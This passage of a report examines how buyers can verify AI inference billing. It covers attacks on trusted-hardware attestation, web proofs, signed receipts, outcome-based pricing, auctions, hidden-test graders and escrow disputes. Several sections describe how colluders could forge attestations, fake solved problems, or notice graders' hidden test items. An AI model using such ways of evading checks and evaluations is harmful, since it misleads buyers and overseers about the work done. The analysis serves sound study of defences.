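### Trust in the chip maker

Song objects that attestation only moves trust from the provider to the chip maker. Anyone relying on the attestation has to trust the maker's root keys, its low-level software, and its ability to keep secrets from leaking out of the chip.

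Bednar replies that a maker such as Intel has no reason to help Venice, Phala or Maple forge an attestation, because they are tiny customers and exposure would ruin its reputation. The reputation argument is stronger here than for a little-known host, because the maker has far more to lose. It is less convincing when the provider spends billions of dollars a year on the maker's chips, or when a government can compel the maker to cooperate.

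An honest maker can also make mistakes. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists new flaws in trusted hardware for every year from 2023 to 2025. One flaw, which Google found in February 2025, let an attacker load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors.

Two more flaws in AMD's system became public in 2026, and attackers can exploit both without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reports that the first let a malicious host forge attestations, so an altered program could pass as a trusted one. Researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about it in August 2025, and AMD published guidance and a list of firmware updates in April 2026. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack with a similar result.

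Bednar points out that once a flaw is public, people know not to trust the affected chips until the maker has fixed them. That protects later payments, but a relying party may already have paid for records that colluders forged while the flaw was secret. About eight months passed between the report to AMD and the public advisory, so holding back payments for a week, as some spot-checking schemes do, would not have helped much.

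### The operator has the machine

Trusted hardware has to protect a program from the person who owns the machine and can open its case. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access extract the secret signing keys of Intel and AMD processors, including fully updated ones. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could use these keys to defeat Nvidia's protection too and run AI models outside trusted hardware. The equipment costs about $1,000, according to Unmitigated Risk.

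A year later, in *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestations on Intel's system after brief access to the machine. They used a device whose parts cost about $159, not counting labour or the research needed to develop it. They could also interfere with protected programs on AMD's system. They informed both makers before publishing.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announce no mitigation for the 2025 attack, because neither company's design covers physical attacks. For one of the earlier physical attacks, Intel (2025) recommended a stronger form of memory protection available on its newer processors. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this would not stop attackers from forging the attestation of a virtual machine they control.

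Confidential computing is usually used to protect a customer from a host, and an attacker has to reach the customer's program without causing alarm. When a provider and a buyer collude, nobody on the premises has any interest in stopping them. They can buy a server, take their time breaking its security, and use it to sign false records about requests they wrote themselves.

A relying party can respond by considering where the machine is. Intel advises relying parties to find out how well the machines they trust are physically protected, and notes that owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. If a relying party accepted records only from the data centres of a large cloud company with no stake in the sale, colluders would have to bribe an employee or tamper with the machine before delivery. A developer might agree to let an outside company host a closed model this way,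 since sellers of confidential computing can withhold a secret, such as the key to encrypted weights, until a machine passes attestation. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes one such system.

This is probably the best defence against physical attacks. However, it excludes providers that serve models from their own data centres and networks of home computers, where an owner who wants to cheat has physical access to the machine. It also requires the relying party to trust the cloud company. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that their prototype required trust in Microsoft's Azure, because Azure did not let them inspect all the software that managed the virtual machine.

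### Providers that design their own chips

Google runs models on chips it designs, called TPUs, and Amazon has a chip called Trainium. Song notes that existing attestation for graphics chips covers neither. If Google added attestation to its TPUs and served its own models on them, it would be both the provider and the holder of the root key. A relying party that doubted Google's receipts would have the same reason to doubt its attestations.

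Such a company could make forgery harder by keeping the root key with a separate team or an outside firm. It could also have a trusted processor from a different maker check the work of an untrusted chip. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes this for ordinary graphics chips. The trusted processor uses secret random numbers to test the graphics chip's results without repeating all the work, and the graphics chip needs no security features. The same idea might work for TPUs.

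The conflict of interest disappears if the company that designs the chip sells it to someone else. Bednar suggests, for instance, that independent providers could build services on Apple's confidential hardware. Apple would then hold the root key but would not profit from a provider's false records.

### Why a larger market needs stronger hardware

Let A be the full cost of breaking the hardware, including equipment, skilled labour and bribes. If attestation works, colluders have to do real computation to collect their reward. Breaking it lets them collect the same reward and save c − k per response, so it pays when

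n(c − k) > A + pL.

In the earlier example, faking saves 99 cents per response. Leaving aside the risk of being caught, a $159 device pays for itself after 161 responses, a $200,000 attack after about 202,000, and an attack that requires $20 million in bribes after about 20 million. In a market of a billion responses, an attacker could spend up to $990 million without losing money. The same chip may therefore be secure enough for a small market but not for a large one.

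The problem is worst when colluders break one chip and use its key to sign an unlimited number of records. A relying party can prevent that by adding up the records from each chip and rejecting any beyond what the chip could have computed. Colluders could still put the broken chip to other work while its key signed false records, but this would save them at most the value of the chip's time. In Galaxy's worked example, a chip rents for $2.74 an hour, or about $24,000 a year, so a $200,000 attack on a single chip would take more than eight years to pay off.

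But much of the cost of an attack goes into developing the method. If colluders spent $200,000 on that and then $159 on each chip, breaking 1,000 chips would cost them $359,000 and save them up to $24 million a year. The limit protects a small market well. In a large market, it forces colluders to buy or rent many chips, which might attract attention, but the attack may still be profitable.

### Web proofs and signed receipts

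Some evidence doesn't depend on the provider's hardware. A web proof, for example, shows that a particular website or API sent a particular message. A notary takes part in the encrypted connection and certifies the exchange. The user can later reveal parts of the exchange while hiding others, such as a password. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust the notary or act as the notary.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) use web proofs for AI agents that call commercial models. The person who hosts such an agent could alter its decisions, and they cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. A web proof lets outsiders check that a decision came from the model's API. In their tests, a call with a proof typically took less than three times as long as a normal one. The overhead depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model, and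 the provider does not have to change anything.

A web proof would help against a buyer who cheats alone. If a consultancy claims that an expensive OpenAI model wrote its report, its client could ask for a web proof that OpenAI's server sent both the text and the usage figures. This would stop the consultancy from writing the report with a cheap model and forging the receipt. The consultancy could still make many requests and show the client only the response it liked best.

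A web proof gives no evidence of the computation behind the message. Grigor and colleagues assume that the API behaves as specified, and they do not study collusion with its provider. Allen and colleagues make the same point about blockchain tools that fetch data from websites, which can establish which site a weather report came from but not whether the report is accurate. Colluders who run their own API can make it send any text and any token count, then obtain a valid web proof of both. A web proof is therefore only about as trustworthy as the company whose server it names. That may be enough for records of modest value if the company is a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars of future profit at stake.

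A signed receipt takes even less computation, because the provider only adds its digital signature to the response and the bill. In tests of the billing system in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, services that issued signed receipts ran at between 94 and 107 per cent of their normal speed. Song dismisses such receipts as statements by the party under suspicion. Their one use is to stop the provider from changing its story. If an audit or a former employee later reveals that a response was fake, the relying party can use the receipt as evidence to claim a deposit or go to court.

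The billing system also requires both companies to sign a receipt whenever a request passes between them, so that either can expose a request the other leaves out. The second signature adds no protection against collusion, because an accomplice would sign a false receipt too.

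## The case for paying for results instead of effort

Spot checks, proofs and trusted hardware are all ways to make a record of effort believable, but some economists and engineers think buyers shouldn't pay for effort at all. Buyers want good answers, and if they pay only for those, a provider gains nothing by exaggerating how much computation it used. A provider that finds the answer with a cheaper model saves money without cheating anyone. Colluders also can't profit from a false computation record if nobody pays for such records.

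*The Rise of Spot Markets for Inference*, a Chaos Labs company blog post, makes a plain version of this argument. Buyers now pay for tokens whether or not the work is usable. Under outcome pricing, the buyer would define a task and a test, providers would quote a price for passing the test, and the winning provider would bear the cost of failed attempts. To break even, a provider has to charge the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt passes.

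Suppose a strong model costs $1 per attempt and passes 80 per cent of the time, so each success costs the provider $1.25. With a weak model that costs 10 cents per attempt and passes 5 per cent of the time, each success costs $2. The provider will choose the strong model without being monitored. If the weak model passes 20 per cent of the time, each success costs only 50 cents, and the buyer has no reason to object.

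### Charging for text the buyer can measure

Charging for characters instead of tokens is a modest step away from billing for effort, and it means a provider gains nothing by misreporting how the model split the text. Velasco and colleagues prove that when a bill adds up a price for each token, the provider gains nothing from misreporting only if each token costs the sum of the prices of its characters. Single characters are also tokens, so a provider could always report the text one character at a time. Every other split must therefore cost the same as that one to remove the gain from misreporting. "Tangier, Morocco" has 16 characters however the provider splits it, and the buyer can count them.

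A provider that switches from charging per token to charging per character can keep its average profit margin by setting the new price at its token price multiplied by the average number of tokens per character, though its profit on individual answers will vary. In a test with a small Llama model, a provider that had previously earned a 20 per cent margin on every answer still made a profit on 92.4 per cent of them. Its losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers in languages other than English.

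Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could still pad its answers. Character billing also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because the buyer can't count characters it never sees.

*The Graded Kilobyte*, a proposal from November 2026, tries to solve both problems. The buyer pays for the visible answer by its compressed size in kilobytes, and nothing for input or reasoning. Anyone can check the bill by compressing the answer with zstd, a free program, and multiplying the compressed size by the posted price. Repetitive text compresses well, so a provider that repeats itself earns little for the extra words.

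Nicholas Sarantinos, who wrote the proposal, rejected computing as the unit of sale because the buyer can't verify an estimate of the operations behind an answer. Electricity customers, by comparison, pay for the power delivered rather than the coal burned. Sarantinos also rejected a price per request, since a provider could split one job into several, and a price based on a quality score, since sellers would dispute the score. Sarantinos reports no trial of the scheme and works for Veltisto.ai, which is developing a commercial version of it.

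A price per kilobyte suits ordinary text better than short answers that need a lot of reasoning. In the earlier example, ten million reasoning tokens cost $500 at list price, and the proof might compress to two kilobytes. To earn the same amount, a seller would need to charge $250 per kilobyte, which nobody would pay for a routine summary. Sarantinos expects sellers to average their costs over easy and hard requests, and to change their prices every few minutes. Frequent changes limit how long a seller can lose money on a run of hard requests, but they don't give buyers with easy requests a reason to stay and subsidise the others.

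### An independent grader

A provider that bills by the kilobyte and doesn't charge for reasoning gains by doing less of it, whereas billing for reasoning rewards doing more. Sarantinos sees this as an advantage, because a developer that achieves the same quality with half the reasoning keeps the savings. But somebody has to check that the quality is the same.

Sarantinos proposes that an independent grader test sellers by generating new problems with known answers and hiding them among customers' requests. At first, about one request in 2,000 would be a test, and the grader would send more if it became suspicious. The strongest public model gets a grade of 100, and buyers can choose a cheaper grade, such as 97 or 85. Sellers never pay to be graded. The grader earns money by buying responses wholesale and reselling them at a slightly higher price.

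A provider that sells 10 million responses a month would face 5,000 hidden tests. Suppose the promised model gets 95 per cent of them right and a cheaper model gets 90 per cent. If the provider always used the cheaper model, its score would fall by five percentage points, far more than chance could explain. If it used the cheaper model for one request in ten, its score would fall by only half a point. Chance typically moves a month's score by about 0.3 points, so the grader might need several months or extra tests to be sure the provider was cheating.

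Sarantinos argues that sellers can't learn to recognise the tests because each one is new. However, some of the tests would use invented programming languages or rule systems, which might stand out from ordinary requests as SWAP's Nim puzzles do. For outputs with no known right answer, such as legal memos, the grader would train a judging model on experts' comparisons. The grader could use the model's judgments to give a seller an average grade, but not to guarantee the quality of any one memo.

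The grader may also profit from inflating grades. If it gives a cheap model a high grade, it can buy that model's responses at a low price and resell them at a high one. Sarantinos expects competing graders to expose each other's mistakes, but concedes that when two graders disagree, the buyer can't tell which one is right.

### Why billing for effort leads to too much of it

A provider that bills for effort may do more computing than the answer is worth, even if it reports every token honestly. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers that can each work at low or high effort. Both charge 25 per cent more than their costs, and the buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The table shows the results, rounded to the nearest cent.

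| Provider and effort | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Buyer's gain | Provider's profit if chosen | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
| First, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Second, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.13 | $0.50 |
| Second, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

The first provider is the buyer's best option whichever effort level it uses. It therefore chooses high effort, which quadruples its profit but costs the buyer 54 cents. Competition doesn't prevent this, because the second provider can't make a better offer.

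Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction instead. Each provider bids a price and the quality it expects to deliver, with quality expressed in money. A platform gives the work to the provider offering the highest net value, which is quality minus price. The buyer pays the value of the winner's quality minus the runner-up's net value. The winner's own price doesn't affect what it receives, so each provider does best to bid its true cost and choose the effort level where quality most exceeds cost.

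In the example, the first provider would choose low effort and offer quality worth $1.40 at a cost of 25 cents. The runner-up would offer a net value of 50 cents, so the buyer would pay the first provider 90 cents. The total gain would rise from 80 cents to $1.15, but the first provider would receive all of the increase. The buyer would gain 50 cents, slightly less than the 55 cents it gained under ordinary billing.

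A provider might win by promising more quality than it delivers. To prevent this, the platform can grade a random sample of the winner's responses and base the payment on the measured quality. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that providers then have no reason to exaggerate.

They compared the two systems in simulated markets. In one market, nine providers each ran a Llama or Qwen model that could answer a question up to 64 times and submit the best attempt. In the other, three providers ran small reasoning models, and the researchers sorted each model's answers into five effort levels by the length of the reasoning. They measured each model's accuracy and token use, took token prices from a public list, and assumed a 25 per cent profit margin. Providers then took turns changing their effort until none could earn more by changing it again. The table gives the results for school mathematics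 questions, in dollars per 1,000 questions.

| | Nine models, ordinary billing | Nine models, auction | Three reasoning models, ordinary billing | Three reasoning models, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Buyers' gain | 5.50 | 7.10 | 7.10 | 7.30 |
| Providers' profit | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Total gain | 5.80 | 7.30 | 7.10 | 7.40 |

With the nine models, ordinary billing led to 16 attempts per question, while the auction's winner made two. The reasoning models used the same effort under both systems, so the small improvement probably came from sending every question to the best provider. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers chose how much a correct answer was worth, so the gains may differ in size in real markets.

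Providers could also rig the auction. If the second provider in the example agreed to make a worthless bid, the buyer would pay $1.40 instead of 90 cents and gain nothing. The two providers could share the extra 50 cents.

### Paying according to observed scores

Many API customers stay only while they are satisfied and can leave at any time. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) look for payment rules that still give the provider a reason to use the promised model. They show that two obvious rules fail.

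The first rule pays a fixed amount for each success. Suppose the buyer needs only one success. On a set of software repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50 per cent of the time at less than a third of the cost. The provider receives one payment either way, so it earns more by secretly using Sonnet. This hardly matters to a buyer with a reliable test, who waits for an average of two attempts instead of 1.6. It matters more if the test misses mistakes that Sonnet makes more often than Opus.

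Under the second rule, the buyer pays only if every response succeeds. It is the cheapest rule when the number of responses is fixed in advance. But if the buyer leaves after the first failure, the provider never gets paid, so it has no reason to spend money on a good model.

Velasevic and colleagues propose that when the buyer leaves, it should pay a fixed sum if the promised model was at least as likely as the cheaper one to produce the observed scores, and nothing otherwise. For the two Claude models, a buyer who leaves after ten responses would pay if six or more had succeeded. An honest provider would meet this standard about 66 per cent of the time, and one that used Sonnet about 38 per cent.

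If each response costs $1 with Sonnet and $3.36 with Opus, a provider saves $23.60 by using Sonnet for ten responses. Doing so also lowers its chance of payment by 28 percentage points, so the fixed sum must be about $84 to outweigh the saving. The buyer would then pay $55 on average for work that cost $33.60, and an honest provider would go unpaid a third of the time. If payment depended on scores over 100 responses, an honest provider would pass about 87 per cent of the time and a cheating one about 14 per cent, so deterrence alone would require a smaller premium. The rule therefore suits large buyers better than small ones.

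A buyer can reduce the risk to honest providers by requiring stronger evidence before it refuses payment, but it then has to promise a larger sum. If the buyer doesn't know how often each model succeeds, the provider can promise an average score instead. The buyer can measure the evidence of a shortfall with an imaginary gambler's bets, as SWAP does.

All this assumes that the buyer can set the terms. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) reports that several prominent providers already promote outcome-based pricing, but warns that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only powerful customers may be able to negotiate it.

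### When grading costs too much

Paying for results requires someone to judge them, and the judging can cost as much as the buyer stood to gain. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a strong model costs $1 to run and produces an answer worth $2, while a weak model costs nothing but its answer is worthless. The buyer can tell the answers apart only by paying $1 for an inspection. A buyer who pays for both the strong model and the inspection spends $2 on an answer worth $2, and so gains nothing.

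Saig and colleagues reduce this cost by using a cheap check to decide when to pay for an expensive one. They tested the idea on answers to 805 prompts. The cheap check was the answer's length, and the expensive one was a human comparison with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without inspecting it, but inspected short answers and paid 47 cents for those that beat the reference. The buyer's expected gain was $1.00 per answer, 14 per cent more than under the best contract without a second check. These figures assume that a good answer is worth $2 and that the provider chooses only which model to run. A real provider could also adjust the length of its answers to suit the contract.

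In theory, a buyer could push its inspection costs toward zero by randomly inspecting fewer answers and promising a larger payment for passing. But if inspections were very rare, the provider would have to wait for an enormous payment that almost never came. Saig and colleagues consider such contracts impractical.

### Disputes over whether the work succeeded

A buyer who pays only for success has a reason to deny that the work succeeded. Some networks try to prevent this by having a program hold the buyer's money until an evaluator approves the work. In *SoK*, a survey of infrastructure for AI agents that trade with each other, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested one such arrangement, a draft Ethereum standard called ERC-8183. The buyer chooses the evaluator and gets a refund if nobody approves the work by the deadline, so an evaluator who sides with the buyer can get them the refund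 by staying silent.

The researchers ran the standard's software on their own machines with tasks that a program could check. They deliberately included evaluators who made wrong decisions or did nothing, so the results show which failures are possible but not how common they are.

| Who or what decides | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator, without an automatic check | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
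| An automatic check that only the evaluator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| An automatic check that the provider can start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The automatic check stopped payment for bad work, but good work still went unpaid until Sun and colleagues let the provider start the check. This works for a formal proof but not for a legal memo, which someone has to judge. The buyer could keep the memo, call it inadequate and take the refund.

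Providers will charge more if they expect unfair rejections. In the earlier example, the provider of a strong model needed $1.25 per success. If the buyer wrongly rejects a tenth of good answers, the provider needs $1.39 per accepted answer.

An evaluator can also favour the provider. *SoK* (2026), a separate survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes providers who bribe evaluators and people who secretly run both the provider and the evaluator. Attackers could also register many evaluators under different names to improve the chance that one of them is selected.

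### Colluders can fake results too

Suppose a network pays $1.10 for every problem that a provider solves for a buyer. A colluding provider and buyer can write a problem whose answer they already know and collect the reward for solving it. The answer is correct, so it passes an automatic check. If this costs them 1 cent and they pay 5 cents in fees, they gain $1.04, as much as they gained from faking records that nobody verified. Requiring proof of computation would at least have forced them to spend $1 on computing. When only a person can judge the result, they don't even need a correct answer, because the buyer can just say it is satisfied.

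A relying party can prevent this by choosing the problems and checking the answers itself. It then buys results directly and no longer has to trust the colluders. But it can't do this if it wants to subsidise whatever other people need.

A failed search is even harder to verify, because there is no result to check. In the earlier example, a search had a 40 per cent chance of finding a proof. If each search costs $500, the provider has to charge $1,250 per proof to break even. A foundation that pays only for a proof loses no money when the search fails, but it can't tell whether the provider spent $500 or gave up after $5.

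A relying party that pays for reports of failure could mix in conjectures it already has unpublished proofs for, and refuse to pay a provider that fails to prove them. This would give some evidence of how thoroughly the provider usually searches, if nobody told it which conjectures were tests. It would be much weaker evidence of how hard the provider worked on any one conjecture, so anyone paying for a report of failure on that conjecture would still need evidence of the computation.
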